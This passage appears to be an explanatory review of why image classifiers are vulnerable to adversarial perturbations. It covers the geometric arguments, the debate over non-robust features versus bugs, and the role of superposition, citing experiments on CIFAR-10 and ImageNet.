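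The simplest proof shows how a network can end up with such a bad direction. It uses d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn from a standard bell curve. When d is 3,072, the points are about 78 apart, so it takes a perturbation of about 39 to change the nearest-example classifier's label. Gao and colleagues compare this classifier with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct label of each point and exactly 0 for every other label. The weights for a label must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points to output 0 on them, which leaves only one possible direction. Each point is about 55 units from the origin, but only about 1 unit of that lies along this direction. A perturbation of a few units therefore changes the network's label, however large d is.

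This argument addresses a weakness in the accumulation explanation. The optimal classifier also withstands much larger random perturbations than aligned ones, and their ratio again grows with √d. Gao and colleagues argue that this gap can't cause the networks' fragility, because good and bad classifiers both have it.

But the proofs depend on strong assumptions. The requirement to output exactly 0 or 1 forces the linear network into its bad direction, and real networks don't have to meet it. For nonlinear networks, the 1/√d result holds only close to a given input, and only if the gradients and the difference between the classes point in random, unrelated directions. Training presumably gives real networks better directions than random ones.

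The experiments support the projection argument better than the figure of 1/√d. In small linear networks with 12 inputs, trained on artificial data, the theory predicted that an attack would need on average 0.33 of the change that would fool the optimal classifier, and the measured average was 0.36. For real images, Gao and colleagues covered part of the upper stroke of a handwritten 7 until a network labelled it 1, and took half the distance between the two pictures as the change needed to fool a person. Attacks on five such images needed between 0.25 and 0.82 of that half-distance, whereas 1/√d would be 0.04. They also compared four pairs of ImageNet photographs, each showing an English springer and an Afghan hound, and the attacks needed 0.06 to 0.08 of the half-distance. These inputs have well over 100,000 values, so 1/√d is below 0.003.

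Another problem with the ImageNet comparison is that the pixel distance between photographs of two different dogs includes differences in pose and background, so half that distance isn't the smallest change that would make a person see the other breed. Picking the nearest example by pixel distance is optimal for the artificial data in the proofs, but it would be a poor way to identify breeds in photographs, for which nobody knows the optimal classifier.

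Compression can also happen inside a network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, 2025) traces some vulnerability to layers that store more features than they have dimensions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, 2026) found that structure that makes a network easy to compress also makes it more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. Ziqing Lu, Gao's co-lead author, argued in a University of Iowa statement (2026) that non-robust features in the training data are therefore not the whole cause.

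### How many images does a network accept as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10, the manifold for "cat" contains every possible image that the network labels "cat" with a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", stopping as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

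They then measure how many dimensions the samples span, mainly with a number called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. If one of them has variance 9 and the other nine have variance 1 each, the ratio is only 3.6, because half of the total variance is in one direction.

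The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network with no robustness to attacks, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore's group infers that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that a person would reject.

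A set that extends in nearly every direction is hard to stay away from. To show this, Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance from a random point in a cube with D dimensions to an ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random position. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Every dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the second term, a large enough radius cancels the distance in the remaining dimensions. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is still a length of about 7, four times the L2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation, so the ellipsoid illustrates the trend but doesn't predict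 that attacks within the usual budget will succeed.

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should accept sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%, and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The sets with fewer dimensions were also further from random noise, at squared distances of up to about 600, compared with close to zero for the sets with the most dimensions. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In one of these networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses, while almost all the other samples looked like noise.

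This evidence is correlational. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to reduce the dimension directly, and a training method that makes a network robust could lower the dimension as a side effect. The relationship also has exceptions. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratio for frogs was 3,016, almost the maximum, so a network can resist many attacks even when a set extends in nearly every direction.

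The comparison to human perception also has a problem. People accept a cat photograph with a little noise added in any direction, so the set of images people would call a cat strictly has all 3,072 dimensions too. The participation ratio largely avoids this problem because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. For instance, if pixel values vary across cat photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.3.

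A more serious difficulty is that the measure depends on where the sampling starts. Random noise already varies equally in all 3,072 directions, with a variance of 1/12 (about 0.08) in each. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to label a noise image "cat" with confidence, the sampling stops almost where it started, and the samples have nearly the same dimension as the noise. This would explain why the samples' variances cluster around 0.1 in all directions for standard networks. It would also explain the result of a control experiment with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, in which a prompt of random letters gave as high a dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

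A ratio of 3,060 therefore mostly means that almost any noise image is very close to an image the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. This closeness is itself a form of adversarial vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances measured from noise closely track distances measured from photographs, so we should expect some correlation between the dimension and robust accuracy, whichever causes the other.

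A fairer comparison would use the same sampling method for people, starting from noise and stopping at the first image that a person confidently calls a cat. These images would probably still be very noisy. Under the same assumption about cat photographs, adding noise as strong as the starting noise would raise their ratio from 10 to about 54, which is still far below 3,060 but much closer to the 250 of the most robust networks. To test whether dimension is the cause, researchers would have to lower it without adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

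## Does the attack break the model, or feed it evidence it was trained to use?

The perturbation offers a way to test whether an attack exploits a defect or real evidence, which geometry alone doesn't show. If the model is working normally on altered evidence, the perturbation should contain patterns that also help classify ordinary images, whereas if the model is malfunctioning, the perturbation should be meaningless outside that one model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and the dispute that followed is mostly about how many attacks their answer covers.

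### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They work with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E stands for the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means the feature predicts the label well.

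A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E[ inf { y · f(x + δ) : δ ∈ Δ(x) } ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations within the budget, and inf is the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with ρ clearly above 0, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can reverse such a feature so that, on average, it no longer indicates the right class.

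An ordinary training loss depends only on how well features predict the label, so minimising it doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. Ears and tails seem like proper evidence to people, but training treats them the same as any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

### A classifier with 900 weak inputs

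*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described an artificial task in which a classifier can't be highly accurate without relying on non-robust features. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak input is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above zero if the label is +1 and slightly below zero if it is −1. With 900 weak inputs, a centre 0.1 away from zero is enough for a classifier to predict the label with high accuracy by averaging them.

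A single weak input has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 30, to 0.033, but leaves the mean at 0.1. The average is therefore three standard deviations from zero and has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.2, which is small compared with the weak inputs' random variation. Shifting each weak input by 0.2 against the label moves its centre from 0.1 to −0.1, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift moves a strong input from 1 to 0.8, so its sign doesn't change.

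| | Right before | Right after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak input | 54% | 46% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average of 900 weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong input | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Usefulness is the average of y · f(x), as defined above. The average of the weak inputs is the most useful feature on ordinary data, but it is non-robust. The strong input is slightly less useful but robust.

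The best possible classifier for this task weighs each input by how much it shifts the odds between the two labels. On a typical example, the weak inputs together shift the logarithm of the odds by 18 towards the correct label, and the strong input shifts it by 2.9. After the attack, the weak inputs shift it by about 18 towards the wrong label, far more than the strong input can offset. The classifier therefore gives the wrong answer, even though it weighs every input correctly for ordinary data.

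No other very accurate classifier can avoid this problem. The strong input is wrong in 5% of ordinary examples, and such a classifier has to follow the weak inputs there. An attacked example with a correct strong input looks just like one of these, and correct strong inputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. An ordinary accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

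Tsipras and colleagues designed the task to contain many weak clues, so it isn't evidence that photographs contain them too. They did find some evidence of such clues in images of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while one trained to resist attacks ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the better-correlated pixels. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. However, a classifier trained on a limited number of images can give weight to pixels that correlate with the label only by chance, which would be a defect.

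### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues looked for useful patterns in the perturbations themselves. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class at random and used PGD to make the network assign that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, which, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.
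3. They gave each attacked image its target class as its label. To a person, most of the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture that plainly shows a dog might have the label "ship".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The visible content of the training images was almost unrelated to their labels, so a network that learned only from visible content would have got about 10% of the test images right. The new network got 63.3% right. The perturbations contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs and help identify what they show, and the network had learned those patterns.

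In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list. Every training image labelled "deer" then showed a cat, so a network that learned from the visible animal would call ordinary cats deer and score close to 0%. The new network labelled 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly and gave only 16.2% the next class. It had learned from the faint patterns even though the visible content alone predicted every training label.

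As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. A network trained on these images with fixed targets labelled only 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the next class, so this time it had learned mainly from the visible content. The original result also held on a separately collected set of test photographs, where networks trained with random targets were 55% accurate and those trained with fixed targets were 44% accurate.

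*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and got similar figures. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

| | Unaltered training images | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
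| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |

The size of the effect depends on the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran the fixed-target version with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. His network labelled 23.7% of the test images correctly and gave 40.4% the next class. Without learning something useful from the perturbations, it would have labelled close to 0% correctly, so it too had learned from them, but it relied more on the visible content than the network of Ilyas and colleagues did.

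### Could something else explain the result?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduce the comments in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and note that two commenters, Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, were sceptical at first but had independently reproduced the result.

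*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines whether the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random targets, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. The attack raises that average to 0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could learn the robust feature from this small difference. With fixed targets, every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, and the attack only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, so a network that learned from it would label ordinary cats as dogs.

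Goh measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training with random targets and 6.8% with fixed ones, while guessing would give 10%. Leakage therefore accounts for part of the random-target result, possibly more than Goh's simple classifier could detect. He found no sign of it in the fixed-target result, so the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is stronger evidence than the 63.3% with random ones.

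Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that new networks also do well on the real task when trained on other kinds of wrong labels, either an existing network's mistakes or its answers to pictures from an unrelated collection. This suggests that the relabelling experiment simply copies the first network's knowledge into the second. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, agree that the second network picks up the first one's features, but point out that it would be accurate only if those features were useful on ordinary images. The experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't simply be recovering the first one's weights.

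*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a flaw in the formal definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The tilted classifier described earlier is an example. It gives a large weight to a second input that is always 0 in ordinary data. Its score meets the definition, although the attack exploits only that useless weight. Nakkiran objects that every data set has non-robust features in this sense, which makes the definition empty.

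The relabelling experiment is a stricter test than the definition. If someone attacked the tilted classifier's training points and gave them the opposite labels, a new classifier could learn only to use the first input with its labels reversed and the second input, which is no help on ordinary data, so it would fail on that data. The networks trained on attacked photographs with fixed targets did much better, so their success can't come from useless weights of this kind.

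### Attacks that contain nothing useful

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that exploit defects. He started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. His attack looks for a perturbation that minimises

L(f, x + δ, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, correct label),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct label. If a pattern really indicates the target class, it should affect all the networks, so the second term discourages the attack from using it.

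At a budget of 8/255, the attack produced the target label on f for 98.6% of images, about as often as PGD did. When Nakkiran tried the same images on a newly trained network, only 0.8% produced the target label, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The network trained on the relabelled images classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 75.9% the next class, so it had learned from the visible content and learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations.

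Nakkiran also designed a task with no non-robust features in the data. The images are entirely black or white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped after a single pass through the training data, the network was robust, so the fragility came from memorising wrong labels.

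Engstrom and colleagues replied that their argument allows for adversarial examples that are bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because attacks can still reverse useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations neither fool other networks nor teach a new network anything useful, which suggests that the two effects are linked.

By the end of 2019, there was good evidence that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but nobody knew how common each kind was among the examples a standard attack finds.

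### How many attacks are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that works without adding or removing features of the data. To find these bugs, they compare the attacked network with four others that have the same design and training but different random starting weights. Such networks tend to have similar decision boundaries, presumably because they have learned the same features. A perturbation that also changes the other four networks' answers has probably altered those features, while one that hardly affects their answers has probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

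They average the output probabilities of the four networks and measure how much the perturbation changes this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then divide by the typical distance between ordinary images from the two classes involved:

JS(F(x), F(x + δ)) / typical JS distance between the two classes,

where F is the averaged output. If an attack makes a network label a cat as a deer, a score of 1 means that the four other networks' output changed as much as it typically differs between a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means that it hardly changed.

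Two experiments support this way of telling bugs from features. In the first, Crawford and colleagues altered attacked images with the same random changes they had used in training: flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. A network trained with such changes should rely on patterns that survive them. Ordinary PGD examples, made at a budget of 16/255, kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. In the second, they trained new networks on relabelled images made with Nakkiran's method. With random targets, these networks scored 11.3% on ordinary images, compared with 62.0% for networks trained on ordinary PGD examples. With fixed targets, the scores were 7.8% and 33.4%.

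Crawford and colleagues then attacked ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD and scored every successful attack. An attack counts as a bug in the table if its score is below 0.10. The table also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Bugs, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
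|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With ordinary training, most of the successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, were. For a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers, the share of bugs also fell, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that attacks that follow the gradient tend to change features when the budget is large enough.

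These percentages describe only the attacks that PGD finds. A perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, so a larger budget doesn't remove any bugs. For nearly every image at 8/255, Nakkiran's method produced perturbations that fooled one network and hardly any others. Bugs are therefore plentiful at that budget, but PGD rarely finds them.

A score above 0.10 doesn't show that an attack worked entirely through features, either. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds, and a perturbation that moves the other networks only a fifth of the way to the target class counts as a change to features. In Nakkiran's experiment, about half of the PGD examples at 8/255 didn't produce the target label on a new network. He used a smaller network and only 10 steps, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many attacks probably combine a change to shared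 features with a quirk of the network under attack.

The measure also assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features of the data. If one network learned a useful pattern that the other four missed, an attack on that pattern would wrongly count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for designs or data sets where performance varies a lot between training runs. The networks also share their design and training data, so they may share defects, such as storing features in ways that make them interfere with each other. An attack on a shared defect would wrongly count as a change to features. The relabelling experiments partly check for this, because a defect unrelated to ordinary images wouldn't help a new network classify them.

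Sharpness-aware training adds evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues looked at how the loss changes around attacked images and found that bugs sit in narrow dips, where a small random change to the image can undo the attack. Images with altered features sit in wider dips, like ordinary images. As the table shows, sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the share of bugs at small budgets. Other researchers had suggested that it does this by making networks learn more robust features.

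To test that suggestion, Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation needed to change the features, using gradients from the other four networks to guide the search. It averaged 0.013 per colour value (about 3/255) with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training had therefore removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before. It improved robust accuracy at 1/255 but made no difference at 5/255 and above.

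### What kind of evidence are non-robust features?

A pattern can predict a label without having much to do with the object in the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They created training images that contained either the robust or the non-robust features of CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on these images with labels, and others without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden parts of a picture, or remove noise from it. They then added a simple classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the original images.

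In the worst of the four cases, training on robust features gave 79% of the accuracy of training on the original images, and non-robust features gave only 31%. The two kinds had been almost equally useful in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which used only ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method, much like the mark in a backdoor attack.

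This is a higher standard than we need to decide whether a model is malfunctioning. An image classifier trained with labels has one task, and it is working as intended when it uses a pattern that helps with that task on new photographs. A network that has to fill in the missing parts of a picture can do well without tracking faint patterns that barely affect the pixels. But the comparison does limit what "useful" means, because much of the evidence that attackers reverse seems to have little value outside classification.

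Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether non-robust features are related to the visible object. Some might be accidents of how people collected the photographs. Others might be small parts of the visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, that look meaningless on their own. The researchers trained networks on relabelled images, so that the networks learned mainly non-robust features, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the visible object, the networks should do no better than chance.

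On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23%. With fixed targets, which rule out Goh's leakage, they scored 11% to 14%. The effect was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. Scores there were 24% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with fixed ones. At least some non-robust features therefore belong to the same patterns that people recognise, though the scores are low enough that many others could be accidents of the data.

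*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the search for non-robust features to biomedical images and reports the finding stated in its title. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test photographs on which robust models do better than standard ones because non-robust features mislead the standard models. A similar effect occurs on a small scale in the artificial task described by Tsipras and colleagues, where the average of the weak inputs is wrong about once in 700 examples without any attack.

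### Can researchers remove non-robust features from the data?

If attacks work by reversing features of the data, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a robust network. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image for each training image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both almost identically. The altered image should contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses and few others. They gave each altered image the label of its corresponding training image, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

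The new network labelled 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 21.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5. At the same budget, a network trained on the original images had a robust accuracy of 0%, and the adversarially trained one had 70.9%. Changing only the training images therefore made a network more robust, which supports the view that the data matter, but the new network lacked most of the adversarially trained network's robustness.

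Later tests were less favourable. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on networks trained this way and found little robustness under an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Crawford and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network at 8/255. Li and colleagues took such results as a sign that some of the vulnerability comes from the model itself and remains even when the data contain only robust features.

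Crawford and colleagues used their measure to check whether bugs explain the gap. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the new network scored below 0.10, so most changed features that the other networks also used. The new network had gone back to using non-robust features. When the researchers repeated the filtering procedure with the new network in place of the adversarially trained one, the altered images still looked like the unrelated pictures they had started from, as they do with a standard network.

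Their explanation builds on Springer and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of feature overlap. An image that contains a dog's robust features also contains smaller patterns, such as textures, that predict the label just as well, and ordinary training can pick out those patterns again. Filtering the data therefore can't determine which features a network will use, because that also depends on how the network processes the images.

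## What happens inside the network, and why do other models fail on the same input?

A perturbation of a few brightness steps barely changes the pixels, but to fool the network, its effect must outweigh the evidence from the original picture by the last layer. Researchers have measured where in the network this effect grows. One explanation for the growth is that networks store features in overlapping directions, which may also explain why an input made to fool one network often fools another.

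### How a perturbation grows

Each layer can stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could stretch it, ranging from 2.75 times for the first layer to 11 times for the fifth. Multiplying the eight limits together gives a maximum growth of almost 800,000-fold. A real perturbation grows far less, because to reach that maximum it would have to point in the most sensitive direction at every layer. Szegedy and colleagues note that large limits don't prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

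In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured how much the effect of an adversarial change grows inside Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At each layer, they divided the size of the change in the activations by the size of the original activations. Averaged over 30 attacked images, this ratio rose through the layers and ended far above the ratio for random noise.

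They then trained a second network to clean attacked images by bringing the pixels as close as possible to the originals. At a budget of 16/255, this reduced the average difference per pixel value from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The small remainder grew again in the later layers. Another cleaning network, trained to restore the original logits instead of the pixels, raised accuracy to 69%, even though its images were further from the originals than the attacked images were. (The attacks didn't take either cleaning network into account, so these figures don't measure robust accuracy.)

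The direction of a perturbation matters inside the network as well as at the input. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared adversarial perturbations made with FGSM to random ones of the same size. In the third stage of the network, the random changes shrank while the adversarial ones grew sharply. The adversarial changes had lined up with the direction that the last unit of that stage stretches most.

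Much of the growth can occur in a single step from one layer to the next. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much the change grew at each step in 12 combinations of network and image collection. They used harmless alterations to set a normal limit for each step. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of the factors for all steps.

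These measurements don't show what the network is responding to. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how an expert traced why a network labelled a picture of a panda as a monkey after an attack. The expert worked backwards through the layers and found neurons that seemed to respond to monkey faces and were active for the top right corner of the picture. The perturbation had made that corner look slightly like a monkey's face, and the effect spread through the layers until it changed the label. In this case, the neurons seem to have responded to a pattern that was present in the altered image.

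### More features than dimensions

Neurons can also respond to a pattern that isn't there. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are roughly

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A layer with 512 neurons has 512 dimensions, so it can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. Networks often need to represent more features than that. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using a layer with 512 dimensions. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap (the product vⱼ·vᵢ) is then about 0.31 between neighbouring directions and about −0.81 between the others.

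To read feature j, a later layer can measure how far the activations extend in direction vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. Most features are absent from an ordinary image, so the interference is usually small, and the network can suppress it by ignoring any reading below a threshold.

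Suppose a feature overlaps each of 50 others by 0.1, and the next layer responds only to readings above 0.2. If the feature is absent and one of the 50 is present at a strength of 1, the reading is 0.1 and the layer suppresses it. If an attacker instead activates all 50 at a strength of 0.05, each adds only 0.005, but together they add 0.25 and the layer responds. The 50 strengths have an L2 length of only 0.35, compared with 1 for the single strong feature, so many small changes in the right direction have more effect than one large change, as they do with pixel values.

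The next layer then responds as if the feature were present, although the picture contains only faint traces of 50 other things. This attack is closer to causing a malfunction than one that reverses a useful pattern, because the network detects a feature that isn't there. But the error is a side effect of a storage method that works well on ordinary images. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that more training data wouldn't necessarily remove this side effect, since superposition can be the best use of limited space even with unlimited data.

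Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that such errors also build up. A false reading in one layer becomes part of the input to the next, where the attacker can combine it with others to produce more false readings. This would help explain why adversarial changes grow through the layers while random ones often don't.

### Does superposition make networks vulnerable?

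Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because networks store more features when each one is rare. Vulnerability to attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

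Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment with networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in between a tenth and all of the inputs. They then attacked each network with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input and measured the reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the reading of the other below zero, where the network ignores it.

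Making features rarer also changes the inputs used for testing, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with more superposition look more robust, because fewer of their features are active at any time. They also tested the effect of robustness on superposition by training networks on a mix of ordinary and attacked inputs without changing how rare the features were. This adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition. Interference between features was about twice as strong in the ordinary network they examined as in the robust one.

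Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't measure its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned features. They reasoned that activations with more superposition are harder to rebuild. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they found that autoencoders using the same number of features rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust networks.

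Reconstruction error is only a stand-in for superposition. It could also fall if a robust network's activations varied in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlapped, though Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower the error. Their experiment also changed only robustness. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18, so they couldn't test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

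They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in each part of ResNet-18, averaged over 100,000 images.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as usual in the last stage, which we would expect if it works by activating many features slightly. But an autoencoder trained only on ordinary images may also need more features to describe any unusual activations.

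Stevinson and colleagues used a version of CLIP to check whether autoencoders capture the attack. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the later layers on the result. For attacked images, this restored the correct label only 1% to 2% of the time in three of the four layers they tried, and 11% of the time in the last. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work.

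### Why would robust training reduce superposition?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network stop storing non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. This would connect superposition with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues.

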